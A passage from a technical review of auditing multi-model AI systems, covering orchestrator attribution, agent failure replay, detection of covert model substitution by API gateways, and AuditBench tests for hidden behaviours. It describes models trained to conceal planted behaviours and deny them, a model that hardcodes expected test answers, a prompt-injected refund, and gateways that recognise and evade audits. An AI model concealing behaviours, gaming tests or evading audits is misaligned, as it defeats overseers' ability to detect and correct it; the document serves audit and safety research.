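Ghosh and colleagues also perturbed prompts in INFORM by removing or masking numbers, shuffling sentences, or deleting cues to reason step by step, and measured how the routing probabilities changed. Changing the numbers affected routing most on GSM8K, while shuffling sentences and deleting reasoning cues had more effect on MMLU and HumanEval. Routing was most sensitive early in training. In some cases the orchestrator became more confident after losing information it needed, which Ghosh and colleagues count as a failure.

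Tests that alter the prompt can help check whether an orchestrator responds to relevant parts of a request. They are weak evidence of which member matters, because every member receives the altered prompt too. If removing a number changes all ten members' openings, the orchestrator could choose differently because of the new openings rather than the missing number. To separate these effects, an analyst could change the prompt for only one of the ten members.

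When numbers or reasoning cues were removed from prompts, accuracy became erratic and fell late in training, which Ghosh and colleagues interpret as a sign of a brittle policy. That inference is doubtful for missing numbers, because most mathematics problems have no recoverable answer without them, and even a perfect orchestrator would fail.

### A fixed chain of models

Some systems have no learned orchestrator. In a cascade, the system asks a cheap model first and moves on to the next only if the first is not confident enough. Ghosh and colleagues adapted INFORM to a cascade of LLaMA-3.2-1B, Qwen2.5-3B and Mistral-7B. The sensitivity of member i is the average of

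|∂p_stop(i | x) / ∂Hᵢ(x)|,

where p_stop is the probability that the cascade ends at member i for input x, and Hᵢ is the entropy of the member's token probabilities. Entropy is high when the model is unsure which token comes next.

A hard threshold has no useful derivative, so the method needs a stopping probability that changes smoothly. Suppose it is

p_stop = 1/(1 + e^((H − 1)/0.1)).

A member with an entropy of 0.5 stops the cascade 99% of the time but has a sensitivity of only 0.07. A member with an entropy of 1 stops it half the time and has a sensitivity of 2.5. Sensitivity is highest for borderline cases and can be tiny for a member that stops the cascade nearly every time.

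In the experiment, the first member stopped the cascade most often, but a later one had the highest gradient sensitivity. Another member had a similar sensitivity, yet skipping it barely changed where the cascade stopped. Sensitivity therefore failed to predict the effect of skipping that member, and a count of stops could fail in the same way.

The cascade version also needs the entropy of the members' token probabilities, while the main version uses only their text. An API that returns only text doesn't provide enough information to compute that entropy, and one that also returns the top few alternatives for each token allows only an approximation.

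### What has to be open

The main version works with closed member models as long as the orchestrator is open. Since BERT's weights are public, the gradient can continue from hᵢ to the individual tokens of member i's opening and would show which words influenced the selection.

INFORM also requires an orchestrator that reads the members' outputs. *ScoutRoute* (2026) describes an orchestrator that instead runs a small scout model on the question and uses the scout's activations and confidence to predict which member would answer best, without running the members. An analyst could find out which of the scout's signals drove the choice. But no member's text enters the decision, so there is no member encoding to take a gradient with respect to, and INFORM's gradient score has no counterpart. The probability of selecting a member reflects the orchestrator's learned prediction of how well that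 member would answer.

#### When the orchestrator is hidden

The paper is inconsistent about what remains possible when the orchestrator is available only through an API. Its limitations section says that the complete framework doesn't work in that case, but an appendix says that practitioners can still use perturbation sensitivity and routing mass to find hubs and fragile dependencies. The claim about routing mass is wrong as stated. Computing routing mass requires summing the columns of C, which is internal to the orchestrator, like an activation, so someone without access to the orchestrator's internals can't do it.

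A log of calls is a partial substitute. An analyst can use it to count how often the system hands over from one member to another, but it contains only the choices the system made, while C contains 100 weights for every request. At 1.44 calls per request, 1,000 requests yield about 440 hand-overs, an average of fewer than five for each of the 90 ordered pairs of different members. The log also has no data on hand-overs from members that never ran, although their rows count fully towards routing mass. It does give a good measure of how often members are actually called. This frequency may be more useful to an auditor than routing mass, but it is a different quantity.

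Perturbation tests lose much of their detail too. Ghosh and colleagues measured changes in probabilities, but an outsider with only a log would see a change only when the system picked another member, and would have to repeat each request to estimate how often that happens. A plain API may return a single answer without showing how many models worked on it. Editing the prompt would then show only how the system as a whole responds, and an outsider could estimate the members' shares only from the style or content of the answers.

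### Why gradients stop at sampled text

Even with access to every model's internals, ordinary backpropagation would not carry a gradient from the orchestrator's decision into a member's network. Suppose a member gives "are" a probability of 0.88 and "is" a probability of 0.12. The sampler draws a random number between 0 and 1 and writes "are" if the number is below 0.88 and "is" otherwise. If it draws 0.5, a small change in the member's activations might move the cutoff to 0.87, but the word, the encoding and the selection stay the same, so the derivative is zero. If it draws 0.875, the same change replaces the word and the encoding jumps. The derivative doesn't exist at the exact point of the jump. Neither a zero derivative nor an undefined one measures how much the member influences the decision.

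The average over many draws does change smoothly, because a small drop in the probability of "are" makes the word appear slightly less often. Analysts can estimate the derivative of that average by sampling many texts and weighting each outcome by the gradient of the text's log-probability. The estimates are noisy for long texts, and computing the gradient requires the member's weights, so the method can't be used with closed members.

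During training, the orchestrator makes its own choice of member differentiable with Gumbel-softmax, which adds random noise to the selection scores and replaces the hard choice of one member with a mixture of all of them. Doing the same for text would mean giving the next model a blend of words, such as "are" and "is", instead of a single word, which a text API doesn't accept.

### Editing the messages between models

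An auditor who can change what one model passes to another has an alternative to gradients. Suppose all member texts travel through a gateway that the auditor controls, while the orchestrator stays closed. The auditor rewords the opening of member i's text, which moves its encoding by δ, and compares the selection probability before and after. The ratio

(log P_after − log P_before) / ‖δ‖

is a finite-difference estimate of the gradient in the direction of δ. If a rewording moves the encoding by a distance of 0.5 and raises the probability from 0.30 to 0.36, the ratio is 0.36. Since INFORM's encoder is a public model with fixed weights, an auditor who knew that the system used it could compute δ exactly.

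Recovering the complete gradient would take at least 768 edits in different directions, each small enough for a linear approximation to hold. Rewordings are rarely that small, and many of the directions may not correspond to any text. It is more realistic to try perhaps twenty rewordings of each member's text and compare the typical changes in selection. This would rank members by how much the selection changes in response to text they might plausibly have written, though it wouldn't reproduce INFORM's gradient scores. The ranking is arguably closer to what an auditor wants to know, because a large gradient can point in a direction that no real text would take.

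An auditor who sees only which member the system picked needs about 180 runs of each version to detect a shift in selection probability from 0.30 to 0.40 at two standard errors. Testing one edit to each of ten members, plus the unedited version, takes about 2,000 runs. If the orchestrator always takes the member with the highest probability, repetition doesn't help, and an edit either changes the choice or has no visible effect. If the auditor can't see the selection, they see only how each edit affects the final answer.

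For many audits, the final answer matters more than the orchestrator's selection. When an auditor edits one model's message, the later models continue from the new text, so the auditor can follow the edit's effect through the whole system, including through sampled text, where gradients stop. For example, replacing a correct sum in the message with a wrong one tests whether the system relies on that sum or corrects it. INFORM's gradient score can't be used to test this, even when the orchestrator is open, because it goes only as far as the selection.

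Editing one message at a time has the same weakness as removing one component at a time. If the orchestrator in INFORM really has three identical Llama members, corrupting one member's message may change nothing, because another can supply the same text. The auditor would first need to know that the three are copies, and then edit all their messages together.

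## What can be learned about a multi-model system from its logs or its answers alone?

Editing a message shows whether later steps depend on it, but after a failure the auditor first has to decide which message to edit. Suppose a customer's message to a support system contains a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The first step looks up the order, the second decides to refund it, the third calls the refund tool and the fourth writes a confirmation. The third step moves the money, but it only carries out the second step's decision. An auditor who has logs and can rerun steps can test this directly.

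### Rerunning a step

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a program that reruns an agent from any step. The program needs a complete record of the agent's input at each step (instructions, tool descriptions and earlier messages) and must be able to call the same model again, but it doesn't need the model's weights.

To test a step, the program restores the state just before it and makes one change. It can draw a new action from the same model, force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the history or switch to another model from that step on. The agent then continues to the end. Because models sample their answers, the program repeats this many times and compares the share of bad outcomes with the original run.

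The basic test only redraws the action. If a new draw often prevents the failure, the outcome depended on what the model happened to choose at that step. But redrawing one step also redraws all the later ones. Suppose the model decides to refund the order 70% of the time, whatever the lookup step wrote, and always carries out its decision. Redrawing either the lookup or the decision lowers the chance of a refund from 100% to 70%, so the two steps look equally important, while redrawing the tool call leaves it at 100%. Shah's rule is to blame the latest step whose effect is clearly different from zero, which here is the decision.

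This rule depends on the number of reruns. If the model would refuse to make the tool call 2% of the time, 20 reruns would probably miss a refusal, but 1,000 would almost certainly catch one and shift the blame to the tool call. The basic test also fails if the model's choice hardly varies. If the hidden instruction produces a refund 99.9% of the time, redrawing the choice almost never prevents the refund, so the auditor has to delete the instruction from the history to find the cause.

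#### Steps that matter only together

Some failures require two mistakes. Suppose a system fails only if steps 1 and 2 both go wrong, as they did in the recorded run, and each goes wrong 30% of the time when redrawn. Redrawing step 1 also redraws step 2, so the chance of failure falls from 1 to 0.3² = 0.09, an effect of 0.91. Redrawing step 2 alone lowers it to 0.3, an effect of 0.70. The two effects add up to 1.61, although redrawing both steps lowers the chance of failure by only 0.91.

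Shapley values divide the 0.91 between the two steps. The program keeps some steps as recorded, redraws the others, and measures how much keeping one more step raises the chance of a bad outcome. Keeping step 1 raises that chance from 0.09 to 0.30 if the program redraws step 2, and from 0.30 to 1 if it keeps step 2. Step 1's Shapley value is the average of these two increases, 0.21 and 0.70, which is 0.455. Step 2 has the same value.

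Shah tested the program on simulated agents with known causes of failure. For an agent with the two-mistake structure above, it gave the two steps 0.44 and 0.45 and an irrelevant third step about 0. For another, it picked out the one decisive step of three. These tests show that the program calculates the right quantities when its assumptions hold, but not that it finds the causes of failures in real agents. In real agents, keeping a recorded step can also produce nonsense, such as a refund for an order that the redrawn lookup never found.

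For a ten-step run, the Shapley calculation takes about 20,000 reruns with 100 random orders and 20 reruns for each combination. Rerunning steps with real tools is risky because each rerun could pay the customer again, and Shah's demonstrations use mock tools. Hosted models may not repeat an action even at temperature 0, so the program reports how often a replayed action matches the recorded one.

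In a multi-model system, the auditor would resample each step from the member model that took it. Switching to another member would show whether that member would have avoided the failure, but Shah's version also switches the model for every later step, so it doesn't isolate one member's contribution to one step.

### Reading a log without rerunning anything

An auditor who can't rerun the system has to work from the log. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a benchmark that tests whether language models can find the cause of a system's failure from its log. It contains 184 failed attempts by 127 systems to answer real-world questions. An algorithm generated 126 of the systems. The other, Magentic-One, was built by hand and accounts for 58 of the failures.

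The benchmark defines a decisive error as an action that, if replaced with a correct one, would have turned failure into success. If a run has several, the earliest counts as the cause. Under Shah's rule, the cause is the latest step at which a new draw still helps. Suppose one agent writes too narrow a search query at step 2, another fails to notice the gap at step 6, and correcting either would save the run. The cause is step 2 by the benchmark's definition but could be step 6 by Shah's rule. Both answers are reasonable, but a method that does well by one definition could do badly by the other.

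The definition describes a rerun, but three experts assigned the labels by reading logs. They spent 84 hours on this and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their initial labels, depending on the expert. They settled the uncertain cases by discussion.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues tested GPT-4o with three ways of reading a log: all at once, one step at a time until it found a mistake, or by repeatedly halving the log to locate the mistake. Reading the whole log at once was best for naming the responsible agent, with an average accuracy of 53.5%, against about 21% for random guessing. Reading one step at a time was best for finding the decisive step, but was only 14.2% accurate, against about 12% for guessing.

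#### Why the visible error is often not the cause

Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems*, give the example of a failed web search. Log readers often blame the agent that reports "no results found" because that failure is obvious. The real cause may be an earlier agent's overly restrictive query, which may look sensible until someone tries a better one.

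Even a perfect reading of the log can't always show whether a query caused a failure. When a search returns nothing, the query is the cause if a broader one would have found the needed page, but not if no such page exists. The log is the same in both cases, so the auditor has to try the broader query to find out. Collecting more logs doesn't necessarily help, because hard questions can make both agents fail more often even if neither agent's mistakes cause the other's.

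Ma and colleagues try to separate causes from symptoms statistically. Their method works out which steps supplied information to which others, estimates how much each agent and step affects the result, and simulates what would have happened if an agent had performed normally. The table compares the method's accuracy, in percent, with that of GPT-4o when it also received the correct answer to the question.

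| Method | Agent, generated systems | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, generated systems | Step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1 | 12.0 | 19.1 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4o, whole log | 54.3 | 55.2 | 12.5 | 5.3 |
| GPT-4o, one step at a time | 35.2 | 34.5 | 25.5 | 7.0 |
| GPT-4o, by halves | 44.1 | 51.7 | 24.0 | 6.9 |
| Ma and colleagues | 48.5 | 56.8 | 36.2 | 18.2 |

The gain in step accuracy is large, but the evidence for it is weak. Ma and colleagues used 80% of the cases for training and 10% for testing, which leaves about 18 test cases. If they split the cases from both kinds of system in the same proportions, only about six test cases came from Magentic-One, and one more correct answer would raise the Magentic-One score by 17 points. Their figures for GPT-4o match those Zhang, Yin and colleagues published for the full benchmark exactly, so the methods probably weren't tested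 on the same cases.

Their causal argument also has a gap. They say that bad data from one agent causes the next agent's failure, but then reverse the arrows to point from the second agent to the first. The reversed arrows help trace a failure backwards, but the harm travels in the same direction as the data.

A repair experiment is more informative because it reran the system. For 50 failed runs, GPT-4o rewrote the step that the method identified as the cause of failure, and the system continued from there. The success rate was 37.8%, compared with 18.3% after random changes and 15.4% with no repair. This suggests that the diagnoses were useful, though the experiment did not compare them with diagnoses from an ordinary reading of the log. Most of the 50 runs must have come from the training or validation data, because the test set was too small to supply them.

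#### Long logs and many logs

GPT-4o did worse without the correct answer, which an auditor may not have either. When it read one step at a time without that answer, it found the decisive step in 15.3% of the generated systems' failures, below the 19.1% expected from guessing. All three ways of reading had near-zero accuracy at finding the decisive step in Magentic-One logs of 93 to 130 steps. Using OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, to read Magentic-One's logs one step at a time raised the score from 7.9% to 13.8%. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may read logs much better, but the logs would still not contain the results of steps that nobody tried.

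Totals over many logs were more accurate than individual diagnoses. All three ways of reading the logs correctly identified Magentic-One's web-browsing agent as responsible for the most failures. That could help a developer decide what to fix first, although a rule that attributed every failure to the web-browsing agent would also rank it first.

### Estimating a substitute's share from the answers

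An outsider with no logs may not know which model wrote an answer. Many customers buy access through a gateway, a service that offers models from several developers through one API. A gateway could save money by sending some requests to a cheaper model than the one it advertises. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) cites a study of unofficial resellers in which about 46% of the endpoints failed an identity check.

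They describe the gateway's answers as a mixture:

Q = (1 − ε)P + εR,

where P is the distribution of answers from the advertised model, R is that of the substitute and ε is the share of requests that go to the substitute. If ε is 0, the gateway is honest, and if ε is 1, it never uses the advertised model. Their test, IRIS, estimates ε from text alone.

With IRIS, an auditor asks for short random strings, such as eight digits. Language models are bad at producing random text, and they differ in how they fail. With minimal reasoning, for example, gpt-oss-120b began 41% of its digit strings with 274. The auditor collects strings from a trusted source of the advertised model and from possible substitutes, then trains a classifier on features such as digit frequencies and repeated runs. The classifier estimates the probability that each new string came from the advertised model.

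A string counts as a "tell" if that probability is below a chosen threshold. Let α be the share of tells among the advertised model's strings, q the share among the substitute's, and f the share among the gateway's. Since the gateway's strings are a mixture,

f = (1 − ε)α + εq, so ε = (f − α)/(q − α).

Suppose α = 0.05 and q = 0.65, and 23 of the gateway's 100 strings are tells. Then

ε = (0.23 − 0.05)/(0.65 − 0.05) = 0.30.

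With 100 strings, the standard error is about 0.07, so the data are compatible with shares from about 0.16 to 0.44, even if α and q are exactly right.

If the auditor doesn't know the substitute, q is unknown too. A substitute with q = 0.35 would produce the same 23 tells at a share of ε = 0.60. But since q can't exceed 1, ε must be at least 0.18/0.95 ≈ 0.19. With 100 strings, sampling error means this lower bound could be as low as 0.10.

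#### How often it detects a substitute

Zhang, Zhang and Qin collected strings from 17 models through OpenRouter, a commercial gateway. The models form 272 pairs of an advertised model and a substitute. They excluded 54 pairs because the substitute produced too few extra tells. For the remaining 218, they simulated gateways with different values of ε and tested each with 80 queries. To simulate an unknown substitute, they removed it from the classifier's training data, which left 198 usable pairs.

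| True share ε | Detected, known substitute | Detected, unknown substitute | Average estimate, known substitute | Average lower bound, unknown substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 3% | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 0.05 | 11% | 14% | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 0.10 | 30% | 32% | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 0.20 | 67% | 61% | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| 0.30 | 85% | 78% | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 0.50 | 96% | 91% | 0.50 | 0.34 |

IRIS therefore detects large shares well but misses most small ones with 80 queries. For an individual pair, its estimate of ε is off by about 0.04 on average. The detection rates also leave out the hardest pairs, many of which are closely related models, such as two Qwen3 models. At a share of 0.30, IRIS detected the substitute at least 95% of the time in only about half of all 272 pairs. It never detected GPT-4o-mini when that model replaced 30% of Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers.

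The false-alarm rate also varied widely. It averaged 1.7%, but for one pair, IRIS wrongly flagged an honest gateway 56% of the time. A stricter statistical test reduced the average to 0.65% and the worst rate to 39%, but lowered the detection rate at a share of 0.30 from 85% to 78%.

IRIS also estimates in advance how many queries an audit needs, but its estimates were too low. Zhang, Zhang and Qin set a target of detecting a 0.30 share at least 90% of the time. With an average of 112 queries, IRIS reached the target for only 17.8% of the pairs it classified as testable. They attribute the shortfall to calibrating on only about 33 strings per pair.

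Small shares take many queries to detect because genuine strings also produce tells. At a fixed α, the number of queries grows roughly as 1/ε². With a threshold that genuine strings almost never cross, a single tell is enough, so the number grows only as 1/ε. If 65% of the substitute's strings still crossed that threshold, 93 queries would have a 95% chance of catching a 5% share. But to keep false alarms below 5%, the auditor would first need more than 5,000 genuine strings to show that tells were rare enough.

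#### What else can raise the alarm

A tell means that a string is unusual for the advertised model, and a different model is only one possible reason. In a test with 80 queries, IRIS flagged a completely different model 78% of the time. It flagged the same model with a different reasoning effort 61% of the time, although the estimated share was much lower (0.14 against 0.53). It flagged small changes in temperature only 8% of the time. Zhang, Zhang and Qin argue that customers can recognise a change in reasoning effort from the token count, but an auditor would still have to check for this before accusing a gateway of substitution.

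IRIS also found differences between 14 of 15 pairs of providers that serve the same open-weight models through OpenRouter. Some providers store the weights with fewer bits per number (quantization) to save memory, but even providers that advertised the same precision differed, possibly because of their software. These differences matter to a customer who cares about exact behaviour, but they aren't evidence that any provider served another model.

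The mixture formula also assumes that the gateway picks a model at random for each request, independently of earlier requests, but some gateways may keep a customer on one model for several requests in a row. In a simulation with blocks of about 16 requests, the estimate of ε was still accurate on average, but the nominal 95% confidence interval contained the true value only 35% of the time, and the detection rate fell from 100% to 77%. Spreading the queries over many sessions would help.

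### Tests that use a copy of the model

IRIS needs a trusted source of the advertised model but doesn't need its weights. For a closed model, the developer's own API can serve as the reference for checking a reseller. Because that API can't be checked against itself, IRIS can't establish whether the developer has always substituted another model there.

An auditor can run a genuine copy of an open model. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) use such a copy to test whether an API runs the same model. For each of 100 prompts, they take one answer from the API and 100 from the local copy, and score each answer by how high its tokens rank among the copy's predictions. If the API runs the same model, its answer's score is equally likely to fall anywhere among the 100 local scores, so its percentile should be uniformly distributed over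 many prompts. They check this with a standard statistical test.

The test works with ordinary prompts, so it is harder for a gateway to recognise than a series of requests for random digits. Zhu and colleagues averaged the test's detection rate over all shares of queries answered by the substitute, from 0 to 1. The average was at least 0.86 when the substitute was the same model with a hidden jailbreak instruction, and 0.39 to 0.64 for versions with 4-bit weights. The test usually missed 8-bit versions, for which the average was at most 0.13.

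Zhang, Zhang and Qin ran their own comparison of IRIS and an adapted version of the rank-based test, using strings of 16 random bits and a substitute share of 0.20. After 32 queries, IRIS had an AUC of 0.995 and the rank-based test had 0.631, where 0.5 is guessing. The result shows that IRIS works better on random strings, but not that it would work better on normal traffic, because Zhu and colleagues designed the rank-based test for varied, ordinary prompts. FLIPS, an earlier test based on random strings, detected complete substitution about as well as IRIS.

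#### Comparing log-probabilities

Log-probabilities make the comparison more sensitive. The auditor gives the local copy and the API the same text and checks whether they assign the same log-probabilities to its tokens. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) considers this the strongest software test, because even small changes to the weights affect the log-probabilities. However, they also varied slightly between graphics processors and between software packages running the same model. Exact text comparison worked less well, because across 100 prompts the outputs from APIs and local copies of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B never matched exactly, even when both always picked the most probable token.

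| Test | What the API must return | What the auditor needs | What the test can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS | Text | Answers from a trusted source of the model; answers from likely substitutes to estimate the exact share | Whether the answers differ, the substitute's share and its likely identity |
| Rank-based test | Text | A local copy of the model | Whether the answers differ |
| Log-probability comparison | Log-probabilities | A local copy of the model | Whether the numbers differ by more than hardware and software can explain |

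Cai and colleagues conclude that none of the software methods they examined is reliable against a determined provider. They suggest secure hardware that can certify which weights a server is running. In their test with an 8-billion-parameter model and 64 simultaneous requests, the hardware reduced throughput by less than 3%, but only the provider can install it.

### When a provider discloses its routing

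Some switching between models or servers is disclosed. OpenRouter lets customers choose which company serves a model and forbid fallback to another. Zhang, Zhang and Qin used these controls to compare providers. OpenRouter also lists the numerical precision that each company advertises. Being able to choose the provider matters because the 14 differences the study found were between companies offering the same model under the same name.

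Disclosure can also be less direct, as with OpenAI's documented model aliases and the version field in Gemini's responses. A customer can learn from these which model the provider says it used, but not whether a particular request went to that model. Cai and colleagues point out that providers might also reroute requests because a model is busy, without intending to deceive. The customer would still need to know, because a researcher who believes all the answers came from one model may draw the wrong conclusions from them.

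### From a routing share to a model's importance

For some multi-model systems, the IRIS approach can estimate without a log how often requests go to each model. Zhang, Zhang and Qin simulated gateways that mixed the advertised model with two or three known substitutes. They averaged the classifier's probabilities over 200 strings and found the mix of models that best matched the average. The largest error in any substitute's share was typically 0.03 to 0.04. An auditor could do the same for an orchestrator that passes each request to one of several known member models, if the members' strings differ enough.

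The result would be each model's share of the requests for random strings, and an orchestrator that reads requests may route medical questions differently. If it sent every string request to its cheapest model and every medical question to its best one, the cheapest model's estimated share would be 100%, even though it never answered a medical question.

A dishonest gateway could do this deliberately by sending any test it recognises to the advertised model. Zhang, Zhang and Qin found that a simple text classifier recognised all 13 plain requests for random strings they tried and three of four disguised ones. They suggest making a real request and asking for the answer to begin with a short random string, which would be harder to separate from ordinary traffic. They accept that a gateway could still evade this test if it understood the request's purpose. For open models, the rank-based test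 avoids much of the problem because its prompts can come from the customer's own work.

A member's share of requests also doesn't show why the system chose it. A member that receives 30% of requests might get them at random, when the other members are busy, or because they are the hardest requests. An auditor who doesn't know the reason can misread the success rates in a log. A small model that answers 95% of its easy requests correctly looks better than a large one that answers 70% of its hard requests correctly, although the small model might fail most of the large model's requests. An auditor with control over the orchestrator could compare the two fairly by sending both a random sample of requests, but the log alone doesn't allow this.

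The mixture formula assumes that one model writes each answer. If one member writes a draft and another rewrites it, the final answer may look like the second model's work even if the first supplied all the facts. Members can also affect an answer without writing any of it, as in INFORM, where the orchestrator reads the openings written by all ten members before selecting one.

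## Do auditors with access to internals find more than auditors with an API?

To compare levels of access, researchers train an odd behaviour into an ordinary model, don't tell the auditors what it is, and count how often auditors with different tools find it.

### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) trained 14 behaviours into copies of Llama 3.3 70B. One copy flatters every user, another subtly favours Russia in policy discussions, and a third gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but treats everyone else normally.

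The 56 models combine 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of hiding them. The first planting method had the model imitate 3,000 chats that demonstrate the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The second trained the model on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which researchers had noticed the behaviour. Many of these models then admitted the behaviour when asked, which would make an audit trivial, so another round of training taught them not to. One version of that round, SFT, had the model imitate transcripts with the confessions edited out. The other, KTO, also used the original confessions as examples of what to avoid, and its models confessed less often.

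The auditor is also a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigates until it has written 25,000 tokens, then makes ten guesses, and another model judges whether any of them is right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the auditor 16 times on every model with each of 13 tool sets. The basic set is ordinary chat, and each of the other 12 adds one tool.

Seven of the added tools don't use activations. Prefilling fixes the first words of the target's answer. User sampling has the target write the user's next message, because training against confessions mostly targets what the model writes as the assistant. Text completion has the target continue raw text with no chat format. Each of these three also has a "scaffolded" version, in which a second model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time and the target responds to all of them. The seventh tool is a set of transcripts of Petri, an automated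 auditor, questioning the target earlier.

The five internal tools are sparse autoencoders, activation oracles, two kinds of steering, and the logit lens, which treats a middle layer's activations as if they came from the last layer and converts them into token scores.

| Tool added to chat | What the auditor must control | Success over all 56 models, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary messages | 35.5 |
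| Petri transcripts | Ordinary messages | 30.9 |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | The format of the whole input | 34.5 to 35.0 |
| Scaffolded prefilling | The format of the whole input | 51.6 |
| Scaffolded user sampling | The format of the whole input | 53.2 |
| Scaffolded text completion | The format of the whole input | 58.0 |
| Steering towards honesty | Activations | 22.3 |

Control over the input format did not help until a second model used it to generate many varied prompts.

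#### Where the internal tools helped

Internal tools helped most on models that had learned from documents and were then trained with SFT not to confess. On these models, the average success rate across the five tools was 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On SFT models that had learned from demonstrations, the success rate was about 34% with or without the tools. On models trained with KTO not to confess, the internal tools did worse than chat alone, by 3.5 points for those that had learned from documents and 3.8 for those that had learned from demonstrations. The four classes are the same size, so the average effect across all the models is within half a point of zero.

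Chance variation between runs gives the comparison in each class a standard error of up to 3.6 points. The losses on KTO models could therefore be noise, and even the gain of 6.7 points may be less than two standard errors.

The averages also include one harmful tool, steering towards honesty, which made models admit to faults they didn't have and led the auditor to follow these false leads. In the class where internal tools helped, the auditor scored 11 points lower with this tool than with chat alone, so the other four tools must have averaged about 11 points above chat alone. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens gave little benefit in any class, so most of the gain came from activation oracles and from a steering vector derived from prefilled confessions. An auditor who already knew which internal tools to use would gain more than the average.

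The best black-box result depends even more on the type of model. Scaffolded text completion succeeded 86.6% of the time on document-trained models with SFT and 82.6% with KTO. Its overall score was 58.0%, which implies an average of about 31% on models trained on demonstrations. A model that learned its behaviour from raw documents may write a similar document when given raw text to continue, but behaviours that arise by accident probably weren't learned from such documents. In the hardest class, demonstrations with KTO, no tool of either kind beat chat by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the twelve tools did worse than chat.

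#### Evidence that the auditor does not use

Sheshadri and colleagues describe a "tool-to-agent gap", in which a tool produces good evidence but the auditor's success rate doesn't improve. Sometimes the auditor ignores the tool. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the auditor never used it.

A tool can also displace better work. Auditors that read the Petri summaries questioned the target about a third as often as auditors with chat alone, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, that were unrelated to the planted behaviour.

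Even relevant evidence may not lead to the right hypothesis. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the auditor asked generic questions about puzzles and missed the cheating.

In another case, a document-trained model was sceptical of AI regulation. With chat alone, the auditor found this in one of 16 runs. The sparse autoencoder showed features about regulation and criticism of government, which were enough for the auditor to succeed in eight runs. Activation oracles raised the number to 14, and two of the scaffolded black-box tools raised it to 15.

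The design also put the internal tools at a disadvantage. The sparse autoencoder, the logit lens and the activation oracle each returned a report on the same 50 general prompts, and the auditor could not request activations for a prompt of its own. The scaffolded tools, by contrast, accepted hints and produced new samples on every call. If a model changes its behaviour only for Anthropic researchers, its activations on a general question about its goals may contain no sign of this. None of the internal tools found that behaviour, while scaffolded user sampling, in which the target wrote user messages that mentioned working at Anthropic, found it in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the SFT models. AuditBench is therefore stronger evidence about these particular tools, some much better developed than others, than about what each level of access could achieve.

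### Which of these tools an API provides

AuditBench counts a tool as black-box if it doesn't use activations, but the three best tools need more access than many commercial APIs allow. Prefilled answers, for example, are no longer accepted by Claude Opus 4.6. User sampling requires the caller to insert the marker that opens a user's turn and let the model continue, and text completion requires turning off the chat format. AuditBench describes its basic chat tools as similar to what most language model APIs offer, so an ordinary API user should expect a result closer to 35.5% than to 58.0%.

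They did not test a scaffolded version of ordinary chat, which an API user could build by having a second model write hundreds of varied questions. Much of the benefit of scaffolding might carry over to chat, but nobody can tell from these results.

Anyone who has the weights can format the input however they like, so white-box access includes the three best tools, even though none of them uses activations. On these models, an auditor with the weights would find considerably more than one with a chat API, mostly by prompting the model in ways the API doesn't allow. A provider could offer the same control over the input without releasing any weights.

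Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, also found that prefilling worked better than internal tools. They trained three kinds of model to use a secret but deny knowing it. The first gives advice that fits a user of a particular gender, the second follows an encoded instruction, and the third gives hints about a secret word. A small model then had to guess the secret. On questions that asked for the secret directly, prefilling the answer or the user's turn led to the right guess more than 90% of the time for both gender and the encoded instruction. Internal tools helped less, and no method worked well on the secret word.

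Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a question without using its secret, so the secret may be absent from the activations. Internal tools did better on ordinary questions, where the model needed the secret to answer.

An earlier draft of Cywiński and colleagues' paper made internal tools look much better at finding the secret word, because the models' training data contained almost nothing unrelated to the secret, which biased the activations towards it. They corrected this by adding ten times as many unrelated chats. Tests on planted behaviours can therefore overstate how well internal tools work. In *AuditBench*, about 11% of the KTO training pairs mistakenly used a user's message as the target text instead of the model's answer. Sheshadri and colleagues fixed the data, retrained the models and repeated every experiment, so earlier versions of the paper may give different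 figures.

### Adding gradients

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested gradient attribution, which AuditBench did not, on 720 small models that make yes-or-no decisions. Each model is a version of Gemma-2-2B that reads ten fields, such as a car's colour and horsepower, and applies a hidden decision tree that uses one to four of them. A third of the models learned to explain their decisions correctly, a third learned no explanations, and a third learned to cite a false rule based on other fields.

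The auditor, again a language model, saw the target's decisions on ten random inputs and had to predict the target's decisions on 90 others. It could also receive one extra kind of information about the same ten inputs. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions.

| Information besides the ten decisions | No explanations | Correct explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
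| The target's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradient for each field | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching (RelP) | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| None, but searching only for decision trees | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

Asking the target works best if it explains itself correctly. Otherwise, the two gradient methods work better than the other internal tools, which add no reliable improvement. The gradient methods gain about 3 to 5 points over using the ten decisions alone.

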